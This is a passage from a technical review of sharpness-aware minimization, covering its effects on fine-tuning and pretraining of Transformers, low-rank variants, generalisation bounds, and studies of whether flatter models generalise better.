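Using SAM only during fine-tuning seems to help much less when the model was pretrained on a lot of data. *Normalization Layers Are All That Sharpness-Aware Minimization Needs* (2023) started from a ViT-S pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned it on ImageNet for nine epochs. Accuracy was 81.62% with SGD, 81.75% with SAM, and 81.84% with the best SAM variant. Each SAM result is the best of three radii, so a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 points is weak evidence of a gain.

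SAM also adds a setting that an engineer can get wrong. *LightSAM* (2025) tried eight settings on a ViT-Small, and SAM's best test accuracy ranged from 61.7% to 94.3%, the widest spread among the SAM-type methods compared. LightSAM adjusts the learning rate and radius automatically to avoid this problem. *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) reduces SAM's computation by calculating gradients for only some of the layers at each step. When fine-tuning DeiT-Small, a ViT with 21.7 million parameters, it cut the time per epoch by 14% compared with a full version of SAM, with almost no loss of accuracy.

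It is unclear whether developers train any of the largest vision models with SAM, and the available evidence gives them little reason to. Chen and colleagues list SAM's two main limitations as that it doubles the computation and that its benefit shrinks on larger datasets. Some large ViTs learn from around 300 million labelled images, far more than ImageNet-21k contains. At that scale, a developer could use the extra computation for a larger model or more images, and no published comparison appears to show that SAM would be the better use of it.

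## Does SAM improve language models?

SAM has a fair record in fine-tuning language models but a poor one in pretraining them. This is consistent with results on ImageNet, where SAM's benefit shrank as the training set grew. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text and usually sees each passage only once. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a much smaller dataset for a particular task.

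### Fine-tuning whole models

Bahri, Mobahi and Tay (2021), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Improves Language Model Generalization*, fine-tuned public copies of T5 in four sizes, with and without SAM. T5 is a Transformer that handles every task by turning one text into another. To save computation, they calculated the uphill gradient on only a quarter of each batch, so SAM made training about 25% slower instead of twice as slow. The table gives scores without SAM, then with it.

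| Benchmark | 77 million parameters | 250 million | 800 million | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE (language understanding) | 67.7 → 68.4 | 75.3 → 78.5 | 84.3 → 84.6 | 87.2 → 89.1 |
| GLUE (an older, easier set) | 79.8 → 79.9 | 84.7 → 85.1 | 86.2 → 88.3 | 89.9 → 90.2 |
| Natural Questions, exact answers | 12.4 → 13.1 | 18.1 → 20.6 | 22.3 → 25.0 | 27.5 → 28.8 |
| SuperGLUE, 5% of the training data | 50.2 → 51.9 | 52.9 → 56.7 | 62.8 → 64.3 | 75.9 → 77.0 |

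Every overall score rose with SAM, and the gains showed no clear trend with model size. At three of the four sizes, the relative gain was larger with 5% of the data than with all of it, as one would expect if SAM limits overfitting.

The evidence is weaker than the table suggests, because Bahri and colleagues ran each experiment once and reported the best saved checkpoint for each task. On one small SuperGLUE task, SAM lowered the 800-million-parameter model's accuracy from 98.2% to 96.4% and raised the largest model's from 96.4% to 100%, which looks like noise. Bahri and colleagues also chose the perturbation radius using the same SuperGLUE scores they report. The Natural Questions result avoids this last problem, because they reused the SuperGLUE radius there without further tuning.

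### Low-rank fine-tuning

Engineers now often fine-tune large models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves each weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product BA is added to W. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

SAM fits awkwardly with LoRA. Nudging B and A by ε_B and ε_A changes the full weight matrix by

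(B + ε_B)(A + ε_A) − BA = Bε_A + ε_B A + ε_B ε_A.

When SAM perturbs A and B, the size of the resulting change to W depends on how large A and B already are, and the two perturbations interfere with each other. B is usually zero at the start of training, so only the term ε_B A remains and SAM probes a small part of the neighbourhood of W. Perturbing W directly would avoid this but would require the gradient of the full matrix, which LoRA avoids storing to save memory.

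*EFlat-LoRA* (2025) computes the perturbation for the full matrix and converts it into an equivalent change to the low-rank part. With RoBERTa-large, a language-understanding model, its average GLUE score was 1.0% above LoRA's and 0.5% above full fine-tuning's. With Qwen-VL-Chat, which answers questions about images, scores rose by 1.5% and 1.0% on two benchmarks. *Bi-LoRA* (2025) uses a second LoRA module to carry the perturbation. *LORENZA* (2025), which covers both pretraining and fine-tuning, combines low-rank gradients with an adaptive form of SAM that needs less computation, and reports better results than LoRA. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trains models on human preferences between answers and perturbs their output scores instead of their weights.

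The measured gains are real but small, and they come from the inventors of each method.

### A much flatter model with a higher loss

Other ways of reaching flat regions do not reliably improve fine-tuning. Caporali, Altschuler and Hanin (2026), in *A new algorithmic approach for finding flat minima*, change only the step size of gradient descent:

η = 4 e^(−κL) L/‖g‖², where κ is a damping constant.

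For a quadratic loss in one weight with curvature a, L/‖g‖² is 1/(2a). Four times that is 2/a, the step size at which gradient descent stops converging. The weights hop back and forth across the valley, which pushes them along its floor towards flatter ground, much as SAM's bouncing does. The damping factor slowly shrinks the hops. Each step needs one gradient, half as many as SAM needs.

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text for 400 steps. Their rule reduced λ_max from 1475 to 27, compared with 486 for AdamW, but its validation loss was higher, at 3.28 against 3.18. With the larger Qwen2.5-1.5B, they used their rule for 500 steps and then switched to Adam for 2,500. The model stayed much flatter than one trained with Adam alone, but its test perplexity was about 1% higher.

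Part of the gap on GPT-2 may come from slower fitting in a short run. The rule's theory also assumes that the loss can reach zero, which it cannot in next-token prediction. In *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), data augmentation made a GPT-2 model sharper but also raised its test accuracy on a synthetic dataset of names.

### Two ways to shorten a gradient

Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*. They trained simplified GPT-2 models on C4, a large collection of web text. SAM's loss on held-out text was usually higher than AdamW's throughout training, even though each SAM step took twice as much compute. Their explanation starts from the penalty form of SAM, in which the optimiser lowers L + ρ‖g‖, the loss plus ρ times the norm of its gradient.

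Consider one weight w, one training example and two possible next tokens. Let f(w) be the output logit of the right token minus that of the wrong one. (Output logits are the scores that the network's final softmax turns into probabilities, and are separate from the attention logits.) The right token has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)), and the loss is −ln p. The length of the gradient is then

|g| = (1 − p) |f′|.

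An optimiser can shorten this in two ways. It can raise p, so that the network is more confident of the right token, or it can lower |f′|, so that the network's output responds less to the weight. The product rule separates the two:

d|g|/dw = −p(1 − p) f′|f′| + (1 − p) d|f′|/dw.

Singh and colleagues call the first the logit path and the second the functional path.

A real network has thousands of output logits per example. Let J be the matrix of their derivatives with respect to the weights, p the vector of predicted probabilities and y the target, which is 1 for the right token and 0 elsewhere. The gradient g is the average of Jᵀ(p − y) over the n examples. Differentiating it once more gives the Hessian as a sum of two matrices, H = H_G + H_F:

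- H_G = (1/n) Σ Jᵀ (diag(p) − ppᵀ) J
- H_F = (1/n) Σ Σ_k (p_k − y_k) ∇²f_k, where f_k is the k-th output logit.

The Gauss-Newton decomposition splits the Hessian of the loss into two parts, H = H_G + H_F. H_G is the curvature the loss would have if the logits were linear functions of the weights, and H_F, the functional Hessian, comes from the curvature of the logits. The penalty adds ρHg/‖g‖ to the ordinary gradient. This term is the sum of ρH_G g/‖g‖ for the logit path and ρH_F g/‖g‖ for the functional path.

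Singh and colleagues regard the logit path as a spurious way to reduce sharpness. The middle factor of H_G, diag(p) − ppᵀ, shrinks to zero as the prediction concentrates on one token, even if that token is wrong. H_F shrinks only if the network predicts the target better or its logits depend on the weights in a simpler way. The one-weight example, where f′ = 1, shows how sharpness can fall through the logit path.

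| Probability of the right token | H_G | Length of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

A confident mistake has as little Gauss-Newton curvature as a confident right answer. But its gradient is almost as long as it can be, and SAM's penalty grows with the gradient's length, so a confident mistake on a single example does not reduce the penalty. The argument is therefore stronger for curvature than for gradient length, which is what SAM lowers. Singh and colleagues report no measurements of how confident their models became.

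### Which path dominates?

Singh and colleagues measured the two paths during ordinary AdamW training. The squared length of a sum of two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths plus a cross term, so they divided each of these three terms by the total to get shares that add up to 1.

In vision Transformers, the logit share began near zero and soon grew to about the size of the functional share, and the two stayed comparable for most of training. In language models, the logit share was close to 1 after the first few steps and the functional share was far smaller. The number of possible answers does not seem to explain the difference. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens and an ImageNet classifier among only 1,000 classes, but the balance was the same as on ImageNet for image collections with many more classes, including Google's JFT.

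The cross term was negative through most of training in both domains, so the two paths oppose each other. In a language model, SAM's extra gradient may therefore work slightly against making the function smoother.

### Changing the update rule

SAM's second gradient, taken at the uphill point w + ε̂, has two ingredients that both change during the uphill move: the derivatives J and the prediction errors p − y. Singh and colleagues' Functional-SAM updates only the first. Averaged over the batch, the two gradients are

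- SAM: J(w + ε̂)ᵀ [p(w + ε̂) − y]
- Functional-SAM: J(w + ε̂)ᵀ [p(w) − y].

Suppose that in the one-weight example p is 0.6 and f′ is 1 at the current weight, while p is 0.5 and f′ is 1.2 at the uphill point. The ordinary gradient has length (1 − 0.6) × 1 = 0.40, and SAM's has length (1 − 0.5) × 1.2 = 0.60. Of the extra 0.20, 0.10 comes from the lower probability, 0.08 from the steeper output and 0.02 from their combination. Functional-SAM uses the error at the current weight and the slope at the uphill point, which gives 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. It needs the same two gradient computations as SAM, and the code differs by a few lines.

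Their second change, preconditioned SAM, alters the uphill move. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate M of that weight's typical gradient size, but SAM's uphill move ignores this scaling. Preconditioned SAM applies it there too:

ε̂ = ρ M⁻¹ g/‖g‖.

Preconditioning is expected to help because gradients tend to point along the directions where H_G is largest, which inflates the logit path. If H_G has curvatures of 100 and 1 in two directions and the nudge is equally long in both, the product of H_G and the nudge is 100 times larger in the first. Dividing the nudge by the curvature beforehand makes the two products equal. Adam's estimate only roughly approximates H_G, but it needs no extra computation. The two changes can be combined by preconditioning the uphill move and keeping the old prediction errors.

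### Results on web text

In a first test, a small model with 2 million parameters had a loss on held-out text of 3.90 with AdamW, 3.91 with SAM, 3.89 with preconditioned SAM, 3.88 with Functional-SAM and 3.86 with preconditioning and Functional-SAM combined. Results from different random seeds varied only in about the fourth decimal place, so gaps of 0.01 or 0.02 are larger than chance variation.

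Singh and colleagues then trained four larger models in two ways. One gave every model 10,000 steps, or about 1.3 billion tokens. The other, compute-optimal training, used about 20 tokens per parameter, which makes good use of a fixed computing budget. They tuned the radius separately for each method and size, though more coarsely for the large models.

| Parameters | Training length | AdamW | SAM | Preconditioned SAM | Both changes |
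|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | 10,000 steps | 3.57 | 3.59 | 3.55 | 3.53 |
| 42.5 million | 10,000 steps | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.44 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | 10,000 steps | 3.28 | 3.29 | 3.27 | 3.25 |
| 1.2 billion | 10,000 steps | 3.08 | failed | failed | 3.05 |
| 23.9 million | Compute-optimal | 3.69 | 3.71 | 3.66 | 3.63 |
| 42.5 million | Compute-optimal | 3.45 | 3.46 | 3.43 | 3.41 |
| 117.9 million | Compute-optimal | 3.12 | 3.13 | 3.11 | 3.10 |
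| 1.2 billion | Compute-optimal | 2.63 | failed | failed | 2.61 |

The methods ranked in the same order in every row. The combined method had the lowest loss, and ordinary SAM did worse than AdamW wherever it finished. At 1.2 billion parameters, SAM and preconditioned SAM hit numerical errors. In the 10,000-step setting, raising the radius gradually from zero prevented these errors and gave losses of 3.08 and 3.07.

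In compute-optimal training, the combined method's loss was 0.06 lower than AdamW's at the smallest size, but only 0.02 lower at the two largest. A 0.02 reduction in loss lowers perplexity by about 2%.

The best radius for SAM was usually around 0.1, the smallest non-zero value that Singh and colleagues tried, and larger values quickly made the loss worse. The combined method worked best with a much larger radius. This fits their account, because a larger radius in SAM strengthens the logit path as much as the functional one, and only the combined method can strengthen the functional path without also strengthening the logit path.

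### The flattest model had the worst loss

After compute-optimal training, Singh and colleagues measured the curvature of the finished models.

| Parameters | Method | Loss | λ_max | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23.9 million | AdamW | 3.69 | 10.61 | 4,898 |
| 23.9 million | SAM | 3.71 | 2.71 | 3,325 |
| 23.9 million | Preconditioned SAM | 3.66 | 5.62 | 3,183 |
| 23.9 million | Both changes | 3.63 | 6.20 | 2,687 |
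| 117.9 million | AdamW | 3.120 | 9.26 | 3,299 |
| 117.9 million | SAM | 3.126 | 3.38 | 2,236 |
| 117.9 million | Preconditioned SAM | 3.108 | 7.42 | 2,920 |
| 117.9 million | Both changes | 3.096 | 8.88 | 2,791 |

SAM flattened the loss surface as intended, but the models trained with it predicted held-out text slightly worse. In the smaller model, SAM cut λ_max to about a quarter of AdamW's value and still produced the highest loss of the four methods. The same happened at 117.9 million parameters, where SAM also had the lowest trace.

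Singh and colleagues conclude that their methods generalise better because they reach flatter solutions. The smaller model's results give this some support, since the combined method had both the lowest trace and the lowest loss. The larger model's results give little support, because the combined method's λ_max was almost the same as AdamW's and its trace was higher than that of SAM, which had the worst loss. The table does not isolate functional sharpness, which a defender of flatness could argue is the only kind that matters.

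Training on a stream of new text also leaves little overfitting for any method to remove. Each batch is new to the model, so the training loss is already close to a test loss. A lower loss here mostly reflects faster learning from the same text. On ImageNet, by contrast, the network trains on each photograph hundreds of times, and SAM's large gains came with a higher training loss.

### Equal steps, double the compute

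All of these comparisons give each method the same number of steps, although AdamW could train for twice as long on the same budget.

Singh and colleagues' figures allow a rough comparison between the combined method and AdamW at similar amounts of computation. In a model with 117.9 million parameters, the combined method reached 3.25 after 10,000 steps, using as much computation as AdamW training on 2.6 billion tokens. AdamW's compute-optimal run used at least 2.4 billion tokens and reached 3.12. Longer training helped several times as much as the better update did. The combined method would make more sense for a developer who has run out of good text but not of computing power. Singh and colleagues say the doubled computation is an obstacle to deployment, but they expect the more efficient versions of SAM developed for vision to carry over to language models.

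### SAM with Muon

Many developers now pretrain language models with Muon, the optimiser that gave Zhong and colleagues their best ImageNet results when paired with spectral SAM. Geetika, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) tried the same pairing on language in *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms*. They continued pretraining GPT-2 small and Pythia-70M from their released weights on educational web text, three times with each method. Their method, SOMA, builds the uphill move from the previous step's gradient and Muon's momentum, so it needs only one new gradient per step.

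| Method | Perplexity, GPT-2 small | Perplexity, Pythia-70M |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 23.12 | 34.03 |
| AdamW with SAM | 23.12 | 33.80 |
| Muon | 22.96 | 33.60 |
| Muon with spectral SAM | 23.09 | 33.65 |
| SOMA | 22.95 | 33.66 |

SAM improved AdamW slightly on one model but not on the other, and it did not improve Muon. Switching from AdamW to Muon helped more than adding SAM to AdamW. On GPT-2 small, spectral SAM and a second two-gradient method took 2.4 to 2.9 times as long per epoch as plain Muon, while SOMA took 3% longer. When the same researchers trained a small image classifier, spectral SAM improved on Muon, from 87.27% to 87.63%, so SAM still seems to help more in vision than in language when the optimiser is Muon.

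In contrast, Zhai, Yan and Zhang (2026) report in *Sharpness-Aware Muon* that adding SAM to Muon lowered validation loss for a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 trained on web text. Their best version moves the weights along Muon's momentum before computing the gradient. Momentum is an average of past gradients, so this direction points uphill on average and back towards where the weights came from. Geetika and colleagues tested a move in the opposite direction, following Becker and colleagues' argument that the last step has usually overshot. This version matched Muon on GPT-2 small and was clearly worse on Pythia-70M, with a perplexity of 35.11. The two groups used different data and starting points. The favourable language result does not yet outweigh the null results, because it appears as plotted loss curves from one setup.

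### Changing the weights after pretraining

Fine-tuning and compression both change a base model's weights after pretraining. A small change raises the loss on the original text less where the curvature is low, so a flat base model may have an advantage that its loss before these changes does not reflect.

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, pretrained models of 20 to 150 million parameters with AdamW and with SAM. SAM's final pretraining loss was similar to or worse than AdamW's, in line with Singh and colleagues' result. They then fine-tuned the models on five datasets and measured how much of their original ability the models kept. In a 60-million-parameter model fine-tuned on computer code, the loss on the original text rose by 0.5 after AdamW pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM pretraining, although both versions learned the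 code equally well.

SAM's models also forgot less when Watts and colleagues compared base models with equal pretraining loss. This suggests that SAM wasn't simply acting like shorter training, which might also have helped because models that have trained for longer can be more fragile. The gap between the methods widened as pretraining grew from 12 billion to 192 billion tokens, whereas SAM's accuracy gains in vision shrink with more data. The benefit was largest when the new task was code or music, and smallest for instruction-following data, which probably resembles the pretraining text more closely.

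A larger test used OLMo-2-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. The researchers trained it on 50 billion more, with either SAM or AdamW. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the SAM version's drop on general benchmarks was 31% smaller than the AdamW version's. After 4-bit quantisation, which rounds each weight to one of a few values, the drop was 40% smaller. SAM was active for little more than 1% of the model's total training text, so it added little computation.

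Watts and colleagues also reduced forgetting without SAM, by using a higher peak learning rate or a shorter final phase of falling learning rates. Neither change adds gradient computations, but both can worsen the base model's loss when taken far enough. The results fit the edge-of-stability account, in which a larger step size keeps λ_max lower.

Geetika and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from sharpness-aware training under quantisation. Rounding Pythia-70M to 4 bits raised its perplexity by 11.0% after training with Muon and by 10.2% with their best sharpness-aware method. The increase was 11.1% with AdamW and 10.5% with AdamW and SAM. On GPT-2 small, the Muon-based models all had perplexities between 23.85 and 23.87 after rounding, with or without SAM.

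## Do flatter Transformers generalise better?

Across large collections of trained Transformers, the flatter models did not reliably do better on new data, and in several collections they did worse. Flatness has more support in theory. SAM was derived from a theorem that bounds a network's expected risk using the highest training loss near its weights.

### The bound behind SAM

Foret and colleagues derived the theorem from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the loss of a network whose weights carry random noise. The argument compares two distributions over the weights. The prior P cannot depend on the training data, and here it is a Gaussian centred on zero. The posterior Q is a Gaussian centred on the trained weights w. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of n training examples,

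expected risk under Q ≤ training loss under Q + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ)) / (2(n − 1)) ].

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(Q‖P), measures how far Q is from P. If the noise has standard deviation σ on each of k weights, and P has a suitable width, the divergence is about ½k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/(kσ²)), which shrinks as the noise grows. At a flat minimum the noise can be large without raising the training loss much, so the loss and the divergence both stay small, whereas at a sharp minimum large noise raises the loss and small noise raises the divergence.

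Foret and colleagues then replaced the average over the noise with the worst nudge of length at most ρ:

expected risk ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε) + √[ (k ln(1 + (‖w‖²/ρ²)(1 + √(ln n/k))²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + smaller terms) / (n − 1) ].

This step assumes that adding Gaussian noise to the weights does not lower the expected risk. Foret and colleagues expect this to hold at the end of training, though not for arbitrary weights.

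As with the bound on description length, a high upper bound on the error does not imply poor generalisation. If the bound allows an error rate of 10% for a flat network and 40% for a sharp one, the true rates could be 9% and 3%. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the precedent of bounds based on the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity. These bounds suggest that higher capacity should hurt generalisation, but in practice networks with a higher VC dimension typically generalise better.

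The guarantee is also uninformative for large networks. ViT-B/16 has about 87 million weights, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images. The ViT that Chen and colleagues trained with SAM had a weight vector of length 354. With a radius of 0.2, the square-root term alone is about 32, although an error rate cannot exceed 1. The proof shows that the bound is uninformative once ‖w‖² exceeds ρ²(e^(4n/k) − 1), which here means once the weight vector is longer than about a quarter of ρ, or 0.05.

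SAM replaces the theorem's square-root term, whose exact form depends on the proof, with weight decay, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the networks that SAM produces. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) describes a second family of results, minima-stability bounds. These start from the fact that gradient descent with a large step size can settle only at flat minima, and bound how badly any such minimum can generalise.

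### Bounds for small networks

Tighter guarantees exist for small networks on simple tasks. Lintilhac and Shaikh studied a one-head Transformer with two attention layers that learns functions of T bits. Any such function is a weighted sum of parities, each indicating whether a subset of the bits contains an even number of ones. The degree D is the size of the subsets, and the sparsity ω is the number of parities.

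They first built a network by hand that computes a given function exactly, and proved that the trace of its Hessian is at most of order ωD³. For a trained network with weight noise of variance σ², the bound on the expected risk then has the form

σ²(O(ωD³) + P) + 2√[ (Σ²/2n)( O(D³ + ωD(ln T)²)/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ) ) ].

The first part comes from sharpness, and P covers the change in curvature away from the minimum. The second comes from the size of the weights, and Σ describes how widely the losses vary across inputs. Increasing the noise σ raises the first part and lowers the second, so the best σ balances them.

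The theorem assumes that the trained network fits its training data perfectly and has no greater weight norm or sharpness than the hand-built one. In Lintilhac and Shaikh's tests, trained networks were about 100 times lower on both measures. But the analysis leaves out layer normalisation and covers only sums of equal-sized parities with positive coefficients.

For ten two-bit parities over 20-bit inputs, the bound becomes informative at 8,192 training examples if P comes from measurements on the hand-built network. If P comes from a proof, the bound needs about 2 billion examples, but only about a million different 20-bit inputs exist.

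The measured gap between training and test loss grew with D and ω, as the bound predicts. The theory also offers an explanation for why writing out intermediate steps helps a Transformer compute the parity of a long string. Each step is then a function of degree 2, and the bound on the error grows linearly with the string's length instead of exponentially. These comparisons are between easier and harder functions, so they don't establish that a flatter network would generalise better than a sharper one on the same function.

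Sun and Lin (2026), in *Generalization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization with Interpolating Neural Networks*, derived a bound that does not contain the number of weights k. They used algorithmic stability, the idea that a network cannot have memorised an example if removing that example barely changes the trained weights. Their network has one hidden layer and sorts inputs into two classes. After T steps of full-batch SAM, the expected gap between its expected risk and its training loss is at most of order g²/n + 1/T, where g is the distance the weights must move from their starting point to fit the training data almost perfectly.

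Under the theorem's strict conditions, the network's width must grow with g⁴ and the radius ρ can be at most 1/(ηT²). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and T = 10,000 steps, that limit is 0.0000001, 500,000 times smaller than SAM's usual default of 0.05. The theorem also allows ρ = 0, which is plain gradient descent, and in the proof a larger ρ only loosens the bound. So the result guarantees that SAM with a tiny radius generalises well in this setting, but does not show that it generalises better than gradient descent. Sun and Lin acknowledge that their bounds do not fully explain SAM's advantage and do not cover attention.

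### Changing sharpness without changing the function

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, raised the more basic objection that the same function can sit at a sharp minimum or a flat one. In a network with ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero, multiplying one layer's weights by a positive number α and dividing the next layer's by α changes the Hessian but leaves every output the same. They proved that, from any minimum with some curvature, a suitable α can make λ_max arbitrarily large.

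Self-attention weights can be rescaled in the same way. The logits depend on the query and key weights only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, so multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10 leaves the logits, attention weights and attention entropy unchanged. The curvature along the query weights falls by a factor of 100, because a nudge of a given length is now a tenth as large relative to the weights, and the curvature along the key weights rises by the same factor. If the largest curvature was 50 in both groups, it becomes 0.5 for the query weights and 5,000 for the key weights, so λ_max is now at least 5,000, but the test loss is unchanged. In the two-weight example with loss ½(xy − 1)², SAM moved along a similar family of equivalent networks.

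Measures based on volume have the opposite problem, because they can make all minima equally flat. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) describes the hypothesis that gradient descent tends to land in flat minima, defined as those that fill a large volume of weight space. For ReLU networks with one hidden layer, Dinh and colleagues proved that the connected region of nearly constant loss around any non-trivial minimum has infinite volume, because the rescaling can continue forever.

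It is less clear how much this rescaling objection matters in practice. Networks that start from similar weights and train in the same way may rarely differ by large rescalings, so raw λ_max could still be informative when comparing them. But λ_max is not a property of the learned function, because rescaling the weights can change it without changing the function.

### Adaptive sharpness

One reply is to measure every nudge relative to the weight it changes. *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) did this layer by layer, multiplying a Hessian measure by the squared norm of the layer's weights. Adaptive sharpness, which Kwon and colleagues introduced in 2021, does it weight by weight. In the version that Andriushchenko and colleagues mainly used, it is the largest rise in loss over all nudges δ with

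|δ_i| ≤ ρ|w_i| for every weight i,

averaged over batches of 256 training examples. With ρ = 0.002, no weight can change by more than 0.2%.

Rescaling does not change the measure, because multiplying a weight by c also multiplies its permitted nudge by c. If a query weight and a key weight are both 1, increasing each by 0.2% raises their product from 1 to 1.004. If they are 10 and 0.1, the same relative increases give 10.02 × 0.1002, which is also 1.004.

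Adaptive sharpness still depends on how confident a classifier is. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying its output logits by 10 changes no prediction but moves both the cross-entropy loss and the sharpness towards zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore also measured adaptive sharpness after dividing each example's output logits by their standard deviation, which turns both (4, 0) and (40, 0) into (2, 0).

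Transformers have further symmetries that this fix does not cover. *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that a meaningful sharpness measure for them must account for more than rescaling. For example, rotating the query and key vectors by the same angle leaves all their dot products unchanged. Suppose the weights are the entries of a query (1, 1) and a key (1, −1), whose dot product is 0. Changing each weight by 0.2% can raise the dot product to 0.008. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the vectors are (0, 1.41) and (1.41, 0). Percentage changes leave the zero weights at zero, so the dot product stays at 0. Adaptive sharpness can therefore differ between two networks that compute the same thing.

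### Correlations across trained models

Andriushchenko and colleagues used these measures to test two hypotheses. The strong hypothesis is that sharpness and test error are highly correlated, and the weak one is that the flattest models generalise well, even if some sharp ones do too. They compared only models with the same architecture and training examples, and measured correlation with Kendall's rank correlation τ. This is the share of model pairs in which the sharper model has the higher test error, minus the share in which it has the lower. A positive τ therefore means that flatter models tend to have lower test error.

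| Models | What varied between them | τ on ordinary test data | τ on shifted test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout and layer skipping, fine-tuning learning rate | Near zero or negative | Near zero or negative |
| 72 CLIP ViT-B/32, fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, epochs, weight decay, label smoothing, augmentation | No useful relation | Consistently negative |
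| 50 BERT, fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Random seed only | At most 0.04 | At most 0.04 |
| 200 small ViTs, trained on CIFAR-10 | Learning rate, SAM radius, augmentation, Mixup | −0.68 without logit normalisation | No clear trend |

The 56 ImageNet models had test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%. With normalised logits, the models formed two sharpness clusters, depending on whether or not training had randomly dropped units or skipped layers, but the clusters did not differ consistently in test error. Without normalisation, the flattest models tended to have the largest errors. ViTs pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k generalised much better but were about as sharp or sharper.

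OpenAI pretrained CLIP on images paired with captions. Among fine-tuned versions of CLIP, the flatter ones consistently did worse on drawings, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. The learning rate probably explains this. High learning rates were associated with flatter solutions, but they also changed more of the features that CLIP had learned from its much larger pretraining dataset, and those features are useful for recognising unusual images.

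The BERT experiment avoids this problem because all 50 models used the same settings and differed only in their random seeds. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and all the models did about equally well on ordinary test pairs. On one part of HANS, a test set on which shortcuts such as counting shared words fail, their error rates ranged from 45% to 95%. Sharpness still didn't predict which models did worse. With a τ of 0.04, the sharper model was worse in 52% of pairs of models and better in 48%.

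On CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues kept only networks with at most 1% training error, where sharpness reflects curvature more than the size of the gradient. For the ViTs, the rank correlation τ between sharpness and test error was −0.68, so the sharper model had the lower test error in 84% of pairs. They also trained 200 ResNets in the same way. Among ResNets with the same augmentation settings, the sharper ones had higher test error, but across all settings τ was 0.30 or −0.36, depending on whether the logits were normalised. The ViTs showed no strong positive correlation even within groups that shared augmentation settings.

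These results conflict with an influential 2019 study, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, in which Jiang and colleagues found a strong positive link between flatness and generalisation across many small convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number photographs. Andriushchenko and colleagues note two weaknesses in such evidence. First, Dziugaite and colleagues argued in 2020 that the protocol could hide settings in which a measure fails. Second, these studies vary the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, which all change the amount of noise in training, so many comparisons that look separate may repeat the same one. More of this noise usually flattens the minimum and improves generalisation in a small ResNet, but in fine-tuned CLIP a higher learning rate flattens the minimum and can worsen generalisation.

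Later correlation studies disagree as well. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) trained GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with many learning rates, batch sizes and weight decays. Under AdamW, ordinary sharpness correlated strongly and negatively with the gap between training and test loss, so sharper models tended to have smaller gaps. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) proposes a new sharpness measure and reports that it correlates strongly with generalisation. Such a measure may well work on the networks its inventors tested, but it is harder to know whether it would work on other data.

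### A model in which the right measure depends on the data

Andriushchenko and colleagues used a diagonal linear network to show why a universal measure may not exist. The network predicts the dot product of an input x and a vector β, where each β_i is the product u_i v_i of two trained weights. If the inputs are whitened, so that XᵀX is the identity matrix, then at a minimum the trace of the Hessian is Σ(u_i² + v_i²) and λ_max is the largest value of u_i² + v_i², up to a constant factor. Multiplying u by α and dividing v by α changes both quantities but leaves β the same.

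Adaptive versions remove that dependence. If the nudge is scaled by √(|u_i|/|v_i|) for u_i and √(|v_i|/|u_i|) for v_i, then average-case sharpness is, up to a factor of ρ², the L1 norm of β, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Worst-case sharpness is the L-infinity norm, the largest absolute value. Scaling each nudge by the weight itself instead gives the sum of the squared entries for average-case sharpness and the largest squared entry for worst-case sharpness. The table compares two possible solutions.

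| Measure | β = (3, 0, 0, 0) | β = (1, 1, 1, 1) | Flatter solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-case, square-root scaling (L1 norm) | 3 | 4 | First |
| Worst-case, square-root scaling (L-infinity norm) | 3 | 1 | Second |
| Average-case, scaling by the weight (sum of squares) | 9 | 4 | Second |

Which kind of flatness predicts generalisation depends on the data. When only a few inputs matter, a low L1 norm is a good sign and the first measure is useful, but when all the inputs matter about equally, the L-infinity norm is the better guide.

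The exact formulas cannot strictly compare rival fits to the same dataset, because only one β can fit the data when the inputs are perfectly whitened. Andriushchenko and colleagues checked the idea by training 200 such networks on a problem with 200 inputs, 90% of them irrelevant. Average-case adaptive sharpness still closely tracked the L1 norm, and its rank correlation with test loss was about 0.8. Worst-case sharpness could rank the same networks in the opposite order.

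### From correlation to intervention

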